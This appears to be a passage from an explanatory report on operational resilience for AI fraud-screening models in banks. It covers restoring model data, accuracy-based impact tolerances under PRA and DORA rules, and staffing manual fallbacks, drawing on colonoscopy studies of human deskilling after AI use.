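The data to restore includes more than payments. A fraud model typically compares each payment with the customer's recent behaviour. If the bank restores yesterday's records, the model will run normally but without any record that somebody changed the customer's phone number this morning, which can be a sign of fraud. The bank also has to back up the model's parameters and thresholds. If bad data has been entering the training set for a week, the bank needs a copy of the model from before that week.

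In the hourly test, the model normally stops 160 of the 200 past frauds. A screening model with fixed parameters gives the same score for the same input, so any change in the result means the model, its software or its data has changed. But the test can't detect a new type of fraud, which the bank learns about from customer complaints, perhaps weeks later.

### Does a limit on downtime miss a degrading model?

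Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that recovery rules of this kind do not cover the most characteristic way AI fails, which is losing accuracy without an outage. If the tolerance is set only as a length of downtime, such a loss never counts towards it.

In the payment example, suppose the model starts catching 60 frauds a day instead of 80, and each missed fraud costs £900. The extra losses are £18,000 a day. If the fault lasted 30 days, as the routing fault in Claude Sonnet 4 did, the model would miss 600 more frauds, costing £540,000, without any downtime.

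Shelby proposes five steps:

1. List every AI component that each important service depends on, including those inside purchased products.
2. Classify each one by how critical it is and by what could replace it. It is "substitutable" if another model could take over, "degradable" if the service could continue in a reduced or manual form, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback.
3. Extend the impact tolerance to correctness, and decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before it counts as failed.
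4. Staff and rehearse the fallback.
5. Add up how much the firm depends on each AI supplier across all its services.

In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces its rule-based transaction monitoring with a model and then scraps the rules. This makes the model irreducible, which a review of its accuracy alone wouldn't reveal. The proposal is untested, though. The paper applies it to three invented cases, and its classification has no numerical scale. Shelby also concedes that the third step is considerably harder for a model that a firm accesses through an outside supplier, because the supplier may change it without notice.

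The PRA's separate statement on model risk, SS1/23, already expects banks to validate their models, monitor their performance and act when a model performs badly. One could therefore argue that a declining fraud model is a model-risk problem, and that a second set of rules would only duplicate the work. Shelby agrees that the monitoring is the same and wants the two teams to share it.

The recovery rules also cover more than Shelby's account suggests. According to the PRA, a service that continues but "has insufficient integrity is not within the impact tolerance". Under DORA, regulators must ensure that firms' tests cover scenarios in which the quality of a critical function "deteriorates to an unacceptable level or fails". Shelby discusses neither passage. A bank that measured only downtime would arguably be misapplying the existing rules.

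The gap is therefore narrower than Shelby claims, but it remains. The PRA's example of poor integrity concerns the data behind a service, and it is unclear whether accurate records combined with a poor fraud model would also count as poor integrity. Neither law defines an unacceptable level of quality. SS1/23 applies only to banks with approval to use their own models to calculate their capital, which leaves out many smaller ones. It also sets no deadline for restoring accuracy, so a bank could discover the decline at a quarterly review and still be following its monitoring plan.

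Shelby's third step would fill this gap with little extra work. The model-risk team supplies the accuracy threshold, and the resilience team attaches a time limit to it. The bank also has to decide when the time limit starts. If it starts when somebody notices the decline in accuracy, slow monitoring makes the bank's recovery look faster than it was. In the payment example, a sudden fault causes at most about an hour and a half of poor screening, because the test runs hourly and the switch takes 30 minutes. The bank needs a separate limit for new types of fraud, measured from the first confirmed complaints.

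### Can people take over again?

Many continuity plans end with a return to manual work. In the example, checking all 500,000 daily payments by hand would take 5,000 reviewers. The fixed rules reduce the number, but they are cruder than the model. If they hold 2% of payments, the bank would need 100 reviewers to check 10,000 payments a day, and it has 20. A fallback that is large enough for ordinary demand can be far too small when every case needs it at once, as with Waymo's remote staff during the blackout. Under Shelby's rule, a fallback without the necessary resources doesn't count as a control.

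The reviewers may also have become less skilled. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

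The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

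The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without access to AI, so the fall could have other causes. The review lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and differences between the patients. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for those that had been recorded.

Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

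| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases, but the results don't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. AI also didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much.

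Two other studies also found no harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe work by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, though doctors may have improved for other reasons over three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later examinations than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

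The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once people work unaided for a while. A bank's fallback is closer to the Polish case, because its reviewers will have been using the model until it failed, and the outage will probably end before they get back into practice.

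The bank can prepare for this during ordinary work by having reviewers handle some payments each week with the model's score hidden, while the model still checks them in the background. The sample should include payments the model didn't hold and copies of known frauds, because reviewers who see only what the model picks out get no practice at finding anything else. If each of the 20 reviewers gets ten known frauds a month, the bank can measure their unaided detection rate to within about six or seven percentage points. It would need several months of results to confirm a decline as small as the one in Poland.

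The bank also needs a staffing plan. It could train 80 other employees to help, or have the rules hold only larger payments. If a fifth of the 10,000 payments are above £2,000, reviewing only those brings the load back to 2,000 a day but lets more small frauds through. If reviewers are out of practice and manage only 80 payments a day each instead of 100, 400 of those 2,000 still go unchecked each day.

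A drill should last a whole working day, because a one-hour exercise is too short for a backlog to build up. It should involve the employees on shift instead of the few who remember working without the model. The PRA warns that tests must not create a material risk of disruption, so the bank could use copies of real payments. The drill should also disconnect the model's supplier completely, because the reviewers' own software may depend on the same supplier, and one outage would then stop both the model and that software.

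A bank can't use the colonoscopy figures to predict how much skill its reviewers will lose. A doctor searches a moving image while the patient waits, whereas a reviewer reads records and can look up more information. Reviewers might lose skill more slowly than doctors because they have more time, or faster because the model does all the searching. The bank can only find out by testing its own staff.
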